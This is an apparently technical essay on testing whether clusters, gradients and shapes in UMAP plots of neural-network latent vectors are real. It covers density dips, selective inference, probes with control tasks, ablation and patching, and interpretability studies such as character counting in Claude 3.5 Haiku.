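- Two round Gaussian clouds in 2,304 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction and centres 20 apart, have a score of about 0.04. Almost no point lies anywhere near the midpoint between them.

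The first score is high because most points in each half are much closer to their own half than to the other. The second is low because the noise in the other 2,303 dimensions makes all distances nearly equal. The silhouette score measures how compact groups are relative to the distance between them, so it doesn't measure whether there is a gap.

Density-based clustering looks for gaps more directly. HDBSCAN, a widely used method of this kind, finds dense regions of points separated by sparse ones, and can leave stray points unassigned. The result depends on settings such as the minimum cluster size, and HDBSCAN can find far too many clusters. *Bracketing Uncertainty in Clustering Under the Manifold Hypothesis* (Kinger, Dyballa and Zucker, 2026) reports 27 clusters from HDBSCAN in recordings of retinal cells, where the best estimate of the true number was at most eight.

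They argue that the data often can't determine the number. Their criterion is the ratio

ρ = Δ / h

where Δ is the smallest distance between two separate pieces and h is the size of the largest unsampled hole within a piece. If two strands of latent vectors are 2 apart and the largest hole along either is 0.2, the ratio is 10 and the gap is easy to recognise. If the largest hole is also 2, the space between the strands looks like any other hole. For graphs that link two points only if each is among the other's k nearest, Kinger and colleagues proved that links between the pieces are very unlikely above one threshold of ρ and very likely below a lower one. Between the two, their method gives a range. For the retinal cells it was 1 to 8, so the recordings may not contain separate groups at all.

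When the question concerns two particular islands, the density along the line between them is the simplest thing to check. If m₁ and m₂ are the average latent vectors of the two islands, the position of a vector x along the line is

t = (x − m₁) · (m₂ − m₁) / ‖m₂ − m₁‖²

which is 0 at the first centre and 1 at the second. A histogram of t should have a dip between 0 and 1. For two equally common Gaussian groups, a dip appears only if the centres are more than two standard deviations apart along the line. At four standard deviations, the density in the middle is 27% of the density at the peaks, and at six it is 2%.

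The line has to come from different vectors than the histogram. Take 1,000 vectors of pure noise in 2,304 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and divide them at random into two groups of 500. The two averages differ slightly in every dimension, and these differences add up to a distance of

√(2304 · (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 3.0

A histogram of the same 1,000 vectors along this line will have two peaks three standard deviations apart, even though the groups are meaningless. New vectors projected onto the line will form a single peak.

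A formal test can replace judging the histogram by eye. ISO-SPLIT, the method in *Unimodal clustering using isotonic regression* (2015), fits a curve with only one peak and splits the data where the curve fits badly. This works for compact groups but fails for a ring around a central cluster, because both groups have the same average and no line can be drawn between their averages. The neighbour graph is more useful in that case.

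The same histogram can test claims of continuity. In *AI-NERD*, Horwath, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder on X-ray measurements of a relaxing material. They clustered the latent vectors in all 64 dimensions and then used UMAP only to display the result, which is a sound approach. But they also took the nearly continuous transition between clusters as evidence of a continuous range of behaviour. K-means divides a continuum as readily as it separates distinct groups, so the clusters alone don't show which is present. Histograms between neighbouring clusters in the 64 dimensions would test this.

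Once the groups are established, the figure can show the true distances between them. *ClusterGraph* (Dłotko, Gurnari and colleagues, 2026) draws each cluster as a node and labels each link with the distance measured in the original space. In one example with four tight clusters, one cluster is at distance 1 from each of the other three, which are at distance 2 from one another. No flat plot, or Euclidean space of any dimension, can reproduce these distances, but the labelled graph records them exactly.

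### Finding groups and testing them on the same data

An ordinary significance test will almost certainly find a difference between groups produced by clustering, even if the data came from a single population, because the test is only valid if someone chose the groups before seeing the data. For example, if you split 1,000 numbers from a single standard normal distribution at zero, the averages of the two halves are about −0.8 and 0.8. A t-test comparing them gives a value of about 42, where anything above 2 normally counts as significant.

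Statisticians call this double dipping. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of remedies, traces warnings about it to the 1940s and quotes Leo Breiman, who called it "a quiet scandal in the statistical community" in 1992.

Finding clusters in one half of the data and testing them in the other doesn't prevent false positives. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, tried this on data generated without groups, assigning the second half to the nearest clusters before testing the difference there. False positives were still extremely common, because assigning the second half to clusters sorts it by the same values that the test compares. In the example with a single normal distribution, cutting the second 500 numbers at zero would again produce averages near −0.8 and 0.8.

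They correct for this by comparing the observed difference only with differences from datasets that would have produced the same clusters. In one of their examples, the cluster averages are 4 apart, and the algorithm would find the same two clusters at any distance above 2.8. To count as evidence, 4 must be surprisingly large among distances above 2.8, which is a much harder standard than being larger than zero. The original method requires a known noise level. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) covers the more realistic case where the covariance has to be estimated, and finds that estimating it makes it harder to control false positives without missing real differences.

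In *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces*, Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to clusters of a neural network's latent vectors. They test whether an input feature, such as the activity of a gene, differs between two clusters. In synthetic experiments, their method kept false positives at the intended rate, while the ordinary test did not. The method requires a network trained on other data, Gaussian noise in the inputs and an encoder built from piecewise linear steps. It doesn't apply directly to language models, because they take words as input and their attention and normalisation steps are not piecewise linear.

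Two simpler options are available for most plots of latent vectors. The first is to plot the histogram of t for new vectors, which is valid because it shows whether they have a gap without first assigning them to groups. The second is to test a variable that was not used in the clustering, such as the language of each text. Shuffling the variable's values among independent inputs shows how large a difference between clusters to expect by chance if the variable is unrelated to the latent vectors.

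### The dispute over clustering in five to ten UMAP dimensions

Many researchers use UMAP to reduce their data to five or ten dimensions instead of two, then cluster the result. BERTopic, a popular tool for finding topics in documents, by default reduces to five dimensions and clusters with HDBSCAN.

Distances between high-dimensional vectors are often nearly equal, which is why researchers commonly reduce the dimension before clustering, as Mizui and colleagues note. Density is also hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions, so HDBSCAN may leave most latent vectors unassigned. UMAP pulls neighbouring points together into groups that HDBSCAN can easily find. Reducing to five or ten dimensions instead of two also forces fewer unrelated points together. The umap-learn documentation recommends running UMAP before HDBSCAN, but warns that UMAP doesn't fully preserve density and can split clusters.

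Adding output dimensions doesn't restore the absolute distances and densities that the neighbour graph leaves out, because UMAP builds the same graph whether the output has two dimensions or ten. An impostor dataset with barely separated groups would give the same ten-dimensional output as the original. A high silhouette score or a clean HDBSCAN result in that output is therefore not evidence of wide gaps in the latent space.

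*ibUMAP* (2026), which examines UMAP followed by HDBSCAN, finds that clusters can also differ between runs even when the overall layout remains similar. Dobesova and colleagues found only moderate agreement between clusters in their two-dimensional UMAP plots and clusters in the original data. Agreement may be better when UMAP keeps five or ten dimensions.

Further analysis based on a two-dimensional plot can be misleading. In single-cell biology, Chari and Pachter examined methods that use each cell's neighbours in such a plot to infer how cells develop. Changing the number of neighbours used for the plot could break continuous paths, point them in the wrong direction or add new ones.

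The objection seems a better reason to doubt the groups as evidence than to avoid the method. Clustering UMAP output is a reasonable way to propose groups, especially when clustering the latent vectors directly leaves most of them unassigned. The proposed groups then need the same tests in the latent space as islands picked out by eye. Clustering the neighbour graph itself is another option, because it uses the same links without the layout step.

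### Testing a gradient against shuffled values

Nearest-neighbour prediction, which confirmed the gradients in the mouse calls, needs a chance level too. If yᵢ is an input's value and ŷᵢ is the average over its k nearest neighbours in the latent space, the score is

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the overall mean. Shuffling the values among the inputs and repeating the calculation gives the chance level, which is slightly below zero. The average of ten random values is itself noisy and adds a tenth to the squared error, so with k = 10 the shuffled R² is about −0.1. If the real R² exceeds all of 199 shuffled ones, the p-value is 1/200.

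The shuffling has to match how the data were collected. In the earlier example of 500 tokens from each of 20 documents, every token has its document's score. If a token's nearest neighbours mostly come from its own document, R² will be close to 1 for any score attached to documents, even a random one. Shuffling token by token gives −0.1, which makes the real result look very strong. Shuffling the 20 scores among whole documents keeps R² close to 1, which shows that a random document score would do about as well as the real one. A better measure would also exclude neighbours from the same document.

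### Comparing a line, a ring and separate groups

A high R² shows that a variable is smooth across the latent space, but a line, an arc and a ring can all produce one. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compare such shapes directly. Each candidate shape is a rule for how far apart two values should be. For dates expressed as a fraction of the year, with δ the difference between two dates, a line has distance δ and a ring has distance

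2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ))

The two rules predict different distances between dates. On a line, 19 January is 0.9 from 13 December and 0.5 from 20 July. On a ring, it is 0.62 from 13 December and 2 from 20 July.

For each shape, the method finds the linear map W that minimises

Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

over all pairs of latent vectors, where d is the distance that the shape requires. It then measures the mismatch on vectors that it didn't use for fitting:

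S = Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ − d(yᵢ, yⱼ))² / Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²

The separate vectors are essential because a map from 2,304 dimensions to three has 6,912 adjustable numbers, enough to arrange a few hundred vectors in almost any shape.

Tiblias and colleagues compared seven shapes: a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, two kinds of ring, and equidistant clusters. Because scores were often close, they counted a shape as preferred only if it had the best average score and differed significantly from every alternative. In three small language models, a ring fitted calendar dates best when the question was who came first, but clusters fitted best when the question was which season a birthday fell in. The same variable can therefore form different shapes depending on the task, so a plot made from one kind of prompt may not apply to another.

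The comparison is biased against clusters. In three dimensions, at most four points can be equally far apart, so a variable with 12 categories can't fit the cluster rule well even if its groups are perfectly distinct. Tiblias and colleagues found similar results with more dimensions, but this is worth rechecking for variables with many categories. A good fit also shows only that the shape exists in some part of the latent space, and something else may produce the pattern in the UMAP plot.

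### Testing for a loop

Persistent homology can test for a ring without using the variable. The method links all pairs of points closer than some distance, fills in every triangle whose three corners are linked, and gradually increases the distance. A loop appears when the links first close around an empty middle and disappears when triangles fill the middle. A loop that lasts over a wide range of distances is more likely to be real than one that soon disappears.

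Suppose a ring of radius 1 represents 24 hours, and inputs are spread around it except in one half-hour of the night. The loop appears at a distance of 0.13, the width of the gap, and lasts until about 1.73, the side of the largest triangle that fits in the ring. UMAP with 15 neighbours could cut this ring open, as described earlier, but persistent homology would still detect the loop. If eight hours were missing, the gap would be 1.73 wide and no loop would appear.

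Noise in many dimensions can hide even a perfect ring. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 2,304 dimensions adds about 46 to every squared distance. The loop then appears at a distance of about 6.8 and disappears at about 7.0, a range so narrow that random variation can erase the loop. Averaging many latent vectors for each hour, or first reducing the vectors to a few principal components, makes the ring easier to detect. The result should be compared with null data processed the same way.

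### Finding the dots that can't be trusted

The tests so far apply to a whole pattern. Two recent tools identify individual dots that UMAP or t-SNE may have misplaced.

In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) ask where a single dot would go if its vector changed and all the other dots stayed fixed. They tested this with t-SNE on two overlapping Gaussian groups by moving one point in a straight line from one centre to the other. Its dot stayed with one group until the point was 47% of the way across, and by 48% it had jumped to the other. A point between two groups can therefore look like a clear member of one of them.

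Their perturbation score measures such jumps. It moves the vector xᵢ a distance λ in both directions along each of the first three principal components, calculates the new position f(xᵢ + λe) each time, and takes the largest value of

‖f(xᵢ + λe) − yᵢ‖

where yᵢ is the dot's original position. If five of the six moves shift the dot by 0.2 and the sixth shifts it by 15, the score is 15. High scores at the edges of islands suggest that the layout has exaggerated the separation.

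The singularity score helps detect small false groups within an island. It is 1/λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the dot's position. A high score means that the loss rises very little when the dot moves slightly in its least stable direction, so a tiny change in the vector may move the dot a long way. When high scores are scattered at random across the plot, the neighbourhood setting is probably too small. Liu and colleagues recommend raising t-SNE's perplexity until the highest scores stop falling quickly.

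They tested the perturbation score on an image classifier's latent vectors. They mixed photographs of the ten kinds of object the classifier had learned with pictures of textures, and t-SNE placed some of the textures inside islands for deer, trucks and cars. In the three islands they examined, a misplaced texture scored higher than a correctly placed photograph about 75% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. The score is useful for choosing which inputs to inspect, but not accurate enough to remove them automatically.

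The exact perturbation score is slow to compute, taking 35 seconds per point on a laptop, or about two days for 5,000 points. Approximating the score and preselecting points at the edges of islands cut the average to 0.47 seconds per point, or about 40 minutes in total. Computing singularity scores for all 5,000 points took 16 seconds. Liu and colleagues give a formula for UMAP's singularity score, but most of their evidence comes from t-SNE.

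Both scores also depend on the assumption that changing one point hardly moves the others. Liu and colleagues checked this on four kinds of data and found changes of 3% to 7% of the layout's overall size. But Bergam and colleagues made two t-SNE islands disappear by adding one point at the mean of the data, so the assumption may fail when a sample contains a vector close to nearly all the others.

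*Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă, 2026) describes the distortions package, which shows how a UMAP plot stretches distances around each point. It replaces dots with ellipses, much as cartographers show how a flat map deforms small circles drawn on a globe. A large ellipse means that UMAP has spread points out there, and a long, thin one means that it has stretched one direction more than another. In a test with two groups of 500 points, one ten times as wide as the other, UMAP drew clusters of similar size, but the smaller ellipses in the wider group revealed the difference.

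The package also finds neighbourhoods that UMAP has broken up. It sorts pairs of neighbouring points into bins by their distance in the data, then looks for pairs that are unusually far apart in the plot for their bin. Suppose the pairs in one bin have a median distance of 0.5 in the plot, and the middle half span a range of 0.2. If the threshold is three times that range above the median, any pair more than 1.1 apart counts as badly preserved. A point with too many such pairs has a fragmented neighbourhood.

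This method flagged 72 of 2,683 blood cells, including some natural killer cells with neighbours among both T cells and monocytes. When Sankaran and colleagues started UMAP from random positions, it split the natural killer cells into two groups on opposite sides of the plot. The package drew lines between the groups because they shared many neighbours, which showed that the gap was false. The user chooses the thresholds, so the number of flagged points has no absolute meaning. The flags are most useful for comparing plots of the same data or deciding which inputs to read first.

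## Finding encoded variables that the plot does not show

A simple classifier can sometimes predict a variable from the latent vectors almost without error, even when a UMAP plot coloured by that variable looks random. UMAP starts from each vector's nearest neighbours, which depend on distance across all dimensions. A variable that affects only one direction adds very little to that distance.

### A variable that barely changes the distances

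Suppose a network encodes 10,000 texts, half of them questions, as latent vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The dimensions vary independently, each with a variance of 1. The network encodes a yes-or-no variable, whether a text is a question, along one dimension, where the average is +1.5 for questions and −1.5 for other texts.

1. The best linear classifier looks only at the sign of that one coordinate. It fails when the noise exceeds 1.5 standard deviations in the wrong direction, so it is right 93.3% of the time.
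2. Two independent values with variance 1 have an average squared difference of 2. Over 1,000 dimensions, the squared distance between two questions therefore averages 2,000.
3. A question and a non-question are also 3 apart on average along the special dimension. This adds 3² = 9, for an average of 2,009.
4. The squared distances from one vector x to all the others vary by chance. Each dimension contributes a variance of 2 + 4xᵢ², which averages about 6, so the standard deviation is about √6,000, or 77.
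5. The 15 nearest neighbours come from the lowest 0.15% of distances, about 2.9 standard deviations below the average. That far out, a shift of 9/77, or 0.12 standard deviations, makes vectors of the same kind about 1.5 times as common as the others.

About nine of a point's 15 nearest neighbours (60%) therefore share its value of the variable, where chance would give seven or eight. In a plot coloured by the variable, the colours would look almost randomly mixed, and without them no one would see two groups. A shuffling test on the neighbours would detect the excess, but the 60% figure makes the encoding look much weaker than it is.

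Larger shifts show how far the two measures can diverge:

| Shift either way | Accuracy of best linear classifier | Added squared distance | Neighbours with the same value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 93.3% | 9 | 60% |
| 2.5 | 99.4% | 25 | 75% |
| 3.5 | 99.98% | 49 | 90% |

A PCA plot would show the variable in this example. The dimension that encodes it has a variance of 3.25, more than any other, so the first principal component would lie close to it. But if two other dimensions had a variance of 20, the plot would show those instead, and the classifier would still be right 93.3% of the time.

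One variable can dominate a trained network's latent vectors even when the network has learned another equally well. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to output two properties of its input, one simple and one complicated. Its outputs for both were perfect on new inputs, and its last layer read both in the same way. Yet the simple property explained over 50% of the variance in the latent vectors, and the complicated one only about 5%. In a plot of the top principal components, the points clustered by the simple property and showed no clear effect of the complicated one.

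Part of the reason is that networks tend to learn simple properties first, and the properties learned first take up more of the variance. Training the network on the complicated property first narrowed the gap. The share of variance is therefore a poor guide to a variable's importance to the network, and a plot that reflects mainly large distances will show some variables more clearly than others that are just as important.

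### Training a linear probe

A linear probe avoids this problem because it can ignore every direction except the useful one. For a yes-or-no variable it calculates a score

w · x + b

from the latent vector x and answers yes if the score is positive. Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. For a quantity such as a count, the score itself is the prediction.

The probe's accuracy must be measured on inputs it wasn't trained on. With 1,000 latent vectors in 2,304 dimensions, a linear classifier can nearly always fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. A probe trained on random labels would do no better than chance on new inputs.

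A probe can also fail because it has too little training data. One simple probe uses the difference between the average vectors of the two classes as w. In the example above, it would classify about 93% of vectors correctly after training on 10,000, 89% after 1,000 and 80% after 200. With few training vectors, small errors in the other 999 dimensions add up and tilt w away from the right direction.

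The split between training and test data also matters. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read how many times a letter occurs in a word. They used several prompt templates for each word, so a random split would have put the same word in both sets, and a probe could have memorised its count. They kept all the prompts for a word on the same side of the split, so the probe had to generalise to new words.

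### Control tasks

A probe may score well even on held-out data because it has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, used it for every occurrence of the word, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so the probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

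They tested probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, on vectors from ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe scored 97.3% on the real task and the linear probe 97.2%, but the larger probe was far better at memorising. Its score is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

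Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe scored 0.6 points higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps the probe memorise.

However, control accuracy depends on the vectors as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the vectors came from a model with random weights. A latent space that identifies words well will therefore raise control accuracy and lower selectivity, even if it also encodes parts of speech perfectly. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the random labels don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but the control task gives it the same label everywhere, so memorising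 each word's label is the best strategy. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to try a simpler probe or a stricter split, but it doesn't show that the variable is absent.

A control is often more useful when it is designed around a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to separate latent vectors that it classed as recovering from those it classed as failed. Success rates differed by position, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The study therefore shuffled the real labels among vectors at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other link between vectors and labels. It scored each probe by its chance of ranking a random recovering vector above a random failed one, where 0.5 is guessing. All 50 probes scored higher than their controls, by an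 average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

A control of this kind rules out only the shortcut it was designed to detect, so a probe for formality can pass it and still rely on sentence length.

### Encoded variables that the network doesn't use

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the variable, as the letter counts illustrate. Datta and colleagues asked small open models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was equally often one, two or three, and most models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Yet at the word's last token, probes recovered the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers, even for words where the model answered wrongly. The probes did worse at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so some of the information was lost before that point. In the last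 layers, a few components also lowered the probability of the correct answer.

Researchers find out what a network uses by changing its latent vectors while it runs and observing the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends this step whenever a study has found a variable by decoding it. Ablation removes part of a vector, for instance by setting it to zero. Activation patching replaces a vector, or part of one, with its counterpart from a run on a different input. If the output then moves towards the answer for that other input, the network uses something in the part that changed.

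*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares probing with patching in an image model that counts black shapes on a white background. In the final layers, probes on the shapes' own tokens predicted the total count with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens had little effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probes were much less accurate, yet patching a shape's token from an image with two shapes into an image with one changed the answer from one to two. Choosing the layer with the most accurate probe would therefore have selected vectors that no longer had much effect on the answer and missed earlier ones that did.

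### Why deleting one direction is a poor test

The most common form of ablation deletes the direction that the probe found. If w has length 1, the new vector is

x′ = x − (w · x) w

and a drop in the network's performance seems to show that it needed the variable. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that this step usually leaves the variable in place. After deleting a probe's direction in small models trained on tasks such as tracking nested brackets, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered vectors. In one case its accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the deletion, and in another it went from 0.987 to 0.988.

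The simplest explanation is that the network stores the variable redundantly. Suppose it stores the same value y in two coordinates, (y, y), and the probe uses only the first. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y perfectly. If later layers read the first coordinate, the network fails even though y is still encoded. If they read the second, the output doesn't change and the variable looks unused.

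A better test keeps removing directions until no linear probe beats chance, then deletes all of them from the running network and compares the damage with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions. In this test, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy, while deleting random directions reduced it by less than 3%. Deleting a single direction from one of these models had almost no effect on one task. The method removes only what a linear probe can read, so a variable encoded in some other way could remain.

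Jiang's result weakens some apparent evidence that networks do not use the variables they encode. For example, *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a network that solves Sudoku and maze puzzles. Probes could decode many task variables from the network, but deleting the directions for those variables had weak effects, or about as much effect as deleting random directions. The network may not use those variables, or it may use them through directions that the deletion left intact.

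### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

In October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues published one of the most complete studies of a single encoded variable. Much of the text used to train language models has lines of limited width, so a model has to predict where each line ends. This requires the number of characters already in the line, the line width and the length of the next word, none of which appears in the model's input.

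The researchers removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks at the right places with high probability at every width. In one of their main examples, lines have at most 50 characters, and the text stops 42 characters into a line, just before the word "aluminum". The space, the word and its full stop would take ten more characters, so the model should start a new line.

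The researchers first tried to find the mechanism with probes and patching alone, and made little progress. A probe can find only a variable that someone has thought to look for, and they trained probes for the wrong quantities because they didn't know that the model keeps the current count separate from the line width, or that it stores the width only at line breaks.

The researchers started with sparse features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 10 million features. Dozens of these were related to line breaks, and reading examples of each wasn't enough to tell them apart. Plotting each feature's average activity against the character count showed that ten features rose and fell smoothly, each over its own stretch of the line. For example, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. For most character counts, two features were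 active at once, and the stretches grew longer as the count rose.

The average latent vectors, one for each count, form the twisting curve described earlier, and six dimensions contain 95% of the variance among these averages. Individual vectors also differ in everything else the model encodes, so the count may account for a much smaller share of their variance.

Averaging can uncover a swamped variable once one knows what it is. In the example with 1,000 dimensions, the averages of 5,000 questions and 5,000 other texts are 3 apart along the special dimension. Noise in the other dimensions combined separates them by only about 0.63.

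The researchers ran two interventions to test whether Haiku uses the curve. In the first, they deleted the subspace that contains the curve from one early layer and, for comparison, deleted a random subspace of the same size. Deleting the curve's subspace made Haiku's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break and changed them little elsewhere. This contrast matters because a subspace can carry several variables at once, so deleting it could have damaged the model in general.

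The second intervention changed the count instead of removing it. In the example that stops after 42 characters, they replaced each latent vector a with

a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ_c is the average vector for count c. They did this at the last two tokens in three neighbouring early layers, and set the earlier token's count six lower so that the two agreed. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model started a new line. This is stronger evidence than the deletion, because the behaviour followed the value that the researchers had put in.

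They also traced how later layers use the count. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count until it lines up with a similar curve for the line width. Each head responds most strongly at a different distance from the end of the line, and together they give a good estimate of the number of characters remaining. The model could not do this rotation if it represented the count as a single number on a straight line. Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so one flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, that boundary ranked a random line break above a random other token 91% of the time.

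This account also predicted a mistake. Some of the counting heads attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in files that record code changes. Inserting "@@" into the example diverted those heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of a line break, which previously had a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 character pairs the researchers tried had only a moderate effect, and pairs that diverted more attention tended to disrupt the prediction more.

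### The same variable in other models

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay et al., 2026) reports a similar curve in Llama-3.1-8B. The encoding was less precise, with the best linear probe reaching an R² of 0.86, compared with 0.985 in Haiku. Three dimensions held 96.8% of the variance among the average vectors, which lay along a helix. Deleting those three dimensions sharply increased the model's errors, while deleting three random ones had almost no effect.

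They then trained the model to bring its latent vectors closer to a perfect helix, without rewarding correct line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while ordinary training on line breaks reduced it to 4.6. Copying just the improved helix into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9, so the training must also have changed something outside those three dimensions. Ordinary training reduced the error most but made the helix only slightly neater, so the neatness of a shape in a plot is a poor measure of how well a model uses the variable.

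Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found the same arrangement of curves in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which used it to finish sentences and strings of characters at a required length. In prompts for a sentence of a set length, such as ten words, patching the token after the number changed where the sentence ended, but only up to layer 18. After that layer, any length information still in the token had almost no effect, though a probe might still find it.

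### Ten features and one curve

The ten features and the curve describe the same encoding. Suppose one feature peaks at 45 characters and the next at 55, and between these counts the first fades steadily as the second grows. At 48 characters their activities are 0.7 and 0.3, and

0.7 × 45 + 0.3 × 55 = 48

so two overlapping features give an exact position. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the latent vectors from the ten features alone, the averages followed the original curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's own direction.

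Someone who saw only the features might conclude that Haiku sorts positions into ten categories, and someone who saw only the curve might conclude that it represents a continuous quantity. A plot of the same tokens would show ten blocks of colour if they were coloured by their most active feature, and a gradient if they were coloured by count. Choosing between the two descriptions is partly a matter of convenience. Features can be found automatically, but they break one variable into many pieces, a complication that Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". The curve is simpler, but drawing it requires knowing the variable.

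Features don't always divide a curve this neatly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* found that several kinds of sparse autoencoder trained on Llama-3.1-8B spread each curve over many partly redundant features. Among the features for years, some responded to the last digit, so they became active once every ten years, while others followed the decade. Any one of these features alone would give a misleading idea of how the model encodes years.

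The study also tested how to recognise features that belong to the same variable. Grouping them by the similarity of their directions didn't work, so a UMAP plot of feature directions may scatter the features of one variable. Grouping them by which ones were active together worked, recovering known variables such as temperature and colour and revealing one that the researchers hadn't been looking for, the degree of measurement error in scientific text.

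### Searching without labels

Sparse features can also miss variables that vary little. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) points out that autoencoders learn by reducing squared error, which favours whatever varies most. In the example with 1,000 dimensions, an autoencoder that ignored the yes-or-no variable would increase its error by only about 0.2% of the total variance.

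Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, try to solve the problem of total distance by rotating the latent space and dividing it into perpendicular subspaces. They then adjust the rotation to bring each vector as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within each subspace, and merge subspaces that share too much information. A vector can therefore have different neighbours for different variables.

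They tested the method on GPT-2 Small, using variables whose role in the model was known from earlier studies. Changing one of these variables should ideally affect a single subspace. On a scale where 0 means the effect is spread evenly over all subspaces and values near 1 mean it is concentrated in one, their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.21 for random subspaces and 0.38 for the better of two divisions based on PCA. A separate UMAP plot of each subspace could show variables that total distance hides, although someone would still have to work out what each subspace encodes.

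## Published UMAP plots of language models, examined

A pattern in a UMAP plot is evidence only about whatever the dots represent, and the seven recent works examined here plot different things. Only three plot a language model's latent vectors or averages of them. Two plot measurements of how each prediction depends on the model's weights, one plots codes that an autoencoder computes from latent vectors, and one plots English descriptions of features.

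### Susceptibility vectors and the "rainbow serpent"

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed a small language model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads through training. For each token in its context, they calculated a susceptibility vector with one number per head.

To get these numbers, they change the model's weights slightly in many random ways, favouring changes that do little damage overall. Let ℓ be the model's loss on the token, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives that token, and let L be its average loss over all text. Let φ be the rise in L when only one head's weights change. The token's susceptibility for that head is

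χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where Cov is the covariance over the random changes. A negative value means that changes which damage the head tend to hurt this token more than the average token, so the head probably helps to predict it. Wang and colleagues take a positive value to mean that the head suppresses the token. But the formula compares the token with the average, so a head that helps with most text and has no effect on this token also gets a positive value.

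Two tokens have similar vectors if their predictions depend on the heads in a similar way. The vector also depends on the correct next token, which the model doesn't receive as input. So an island of space characters in this plot isn't evidence that the model's latent vectors form one.

The researchers used 260,000 tokens, 20,000 from each of 13 kinds of text. They standardised each of the 16 columns and ran UMAP in three dimensions with n_neighbors = 45 and min_dist = 0.1. When they coloured the dots by type of token, the plot looked like a long striped snake, which they named the rainbow serpent.

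Wang and colleagues list UMAP's common faults but argue that these don't affect their findings, because the patterns are large and depend on which points are near each other. They also varied n_neighbors from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed anything that didn't appear in every picture. This is a good defence of claims about which tokens belong together, but not of claims about the width of the snake or the gaps in it, because UMAP can produce the same picture from strongly and weakly separated data.

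They checked the most important of these claims without UMAP. The snake is long and thin because the first principal component holds 95% of the variance. For 16 standardised columns, that means the heads typically correlate with each other at about 0.95.

They also saw the snake grow thicker between training steps 9,000 and 17,500, as tokens that complete a repeated pair (such as the second "cat" in "the cat … the cat") moved to one side. Over the same period, the second principal component's share of these tokens' variance rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. This supports the UMAP observation, which on its own could have come from the way UMAP evens out density. Earlier studies of the same model found that the heads that complete repeated pairs develop at about this time.

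### The spacing fin

The main new finding is a fin on the snake's back, made of spaces that follow other spaces. The further out a dot lies, the more spaces tend to come before it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model develops some structure for telling spacing tokens apart and counting them, though they say they can't yet explain how it works.

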